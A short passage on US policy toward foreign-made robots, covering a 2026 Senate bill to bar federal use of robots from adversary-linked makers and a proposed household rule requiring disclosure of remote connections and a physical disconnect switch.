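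American lawmakers have focused on where robots come from. Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced the American Security Robotics Act in 2026. The bill would stop the federal government from buying or using ground robots, including humanoids, made by companies linked to China or other foreign adversaries. Its supporters worry that these robots could send data abroad or be controlled from there.

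The Go1 finding gives that worry some basis. A ban on buying is also easy to apply, because an official can check the manufacturer's name without examining the robot's code. But it would exclude a Chinese robot whose link had been physically removed and allow an American one with an insecure link. It also wouldn't cover private homes, where people may be choosing mainly from Chinese models, since China has over 90 per cent of the market, according to AiSeek. A rule for households could require every maker, wherever it is based, to disclose each remote connection and give the owner a physical switch that disconnects it without disabling the emergency stop.
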